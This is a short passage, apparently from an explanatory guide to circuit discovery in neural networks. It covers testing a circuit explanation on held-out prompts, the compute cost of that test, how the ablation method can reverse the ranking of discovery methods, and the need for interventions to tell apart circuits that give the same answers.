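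5. Test the final explanation on held-out prompts. This can rule out that the search fitted the explanation to its own data. It takes one forward pass per prompt for each kind of replacement value, or a few hundred passes in a typical study. Seth and colleagues built six separate diagnostics into their software because changing only the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Held-out prompts cannot separate two circuits that give the same answers. As in the example with two pathways, that takes an intervention for which their predictions differ.
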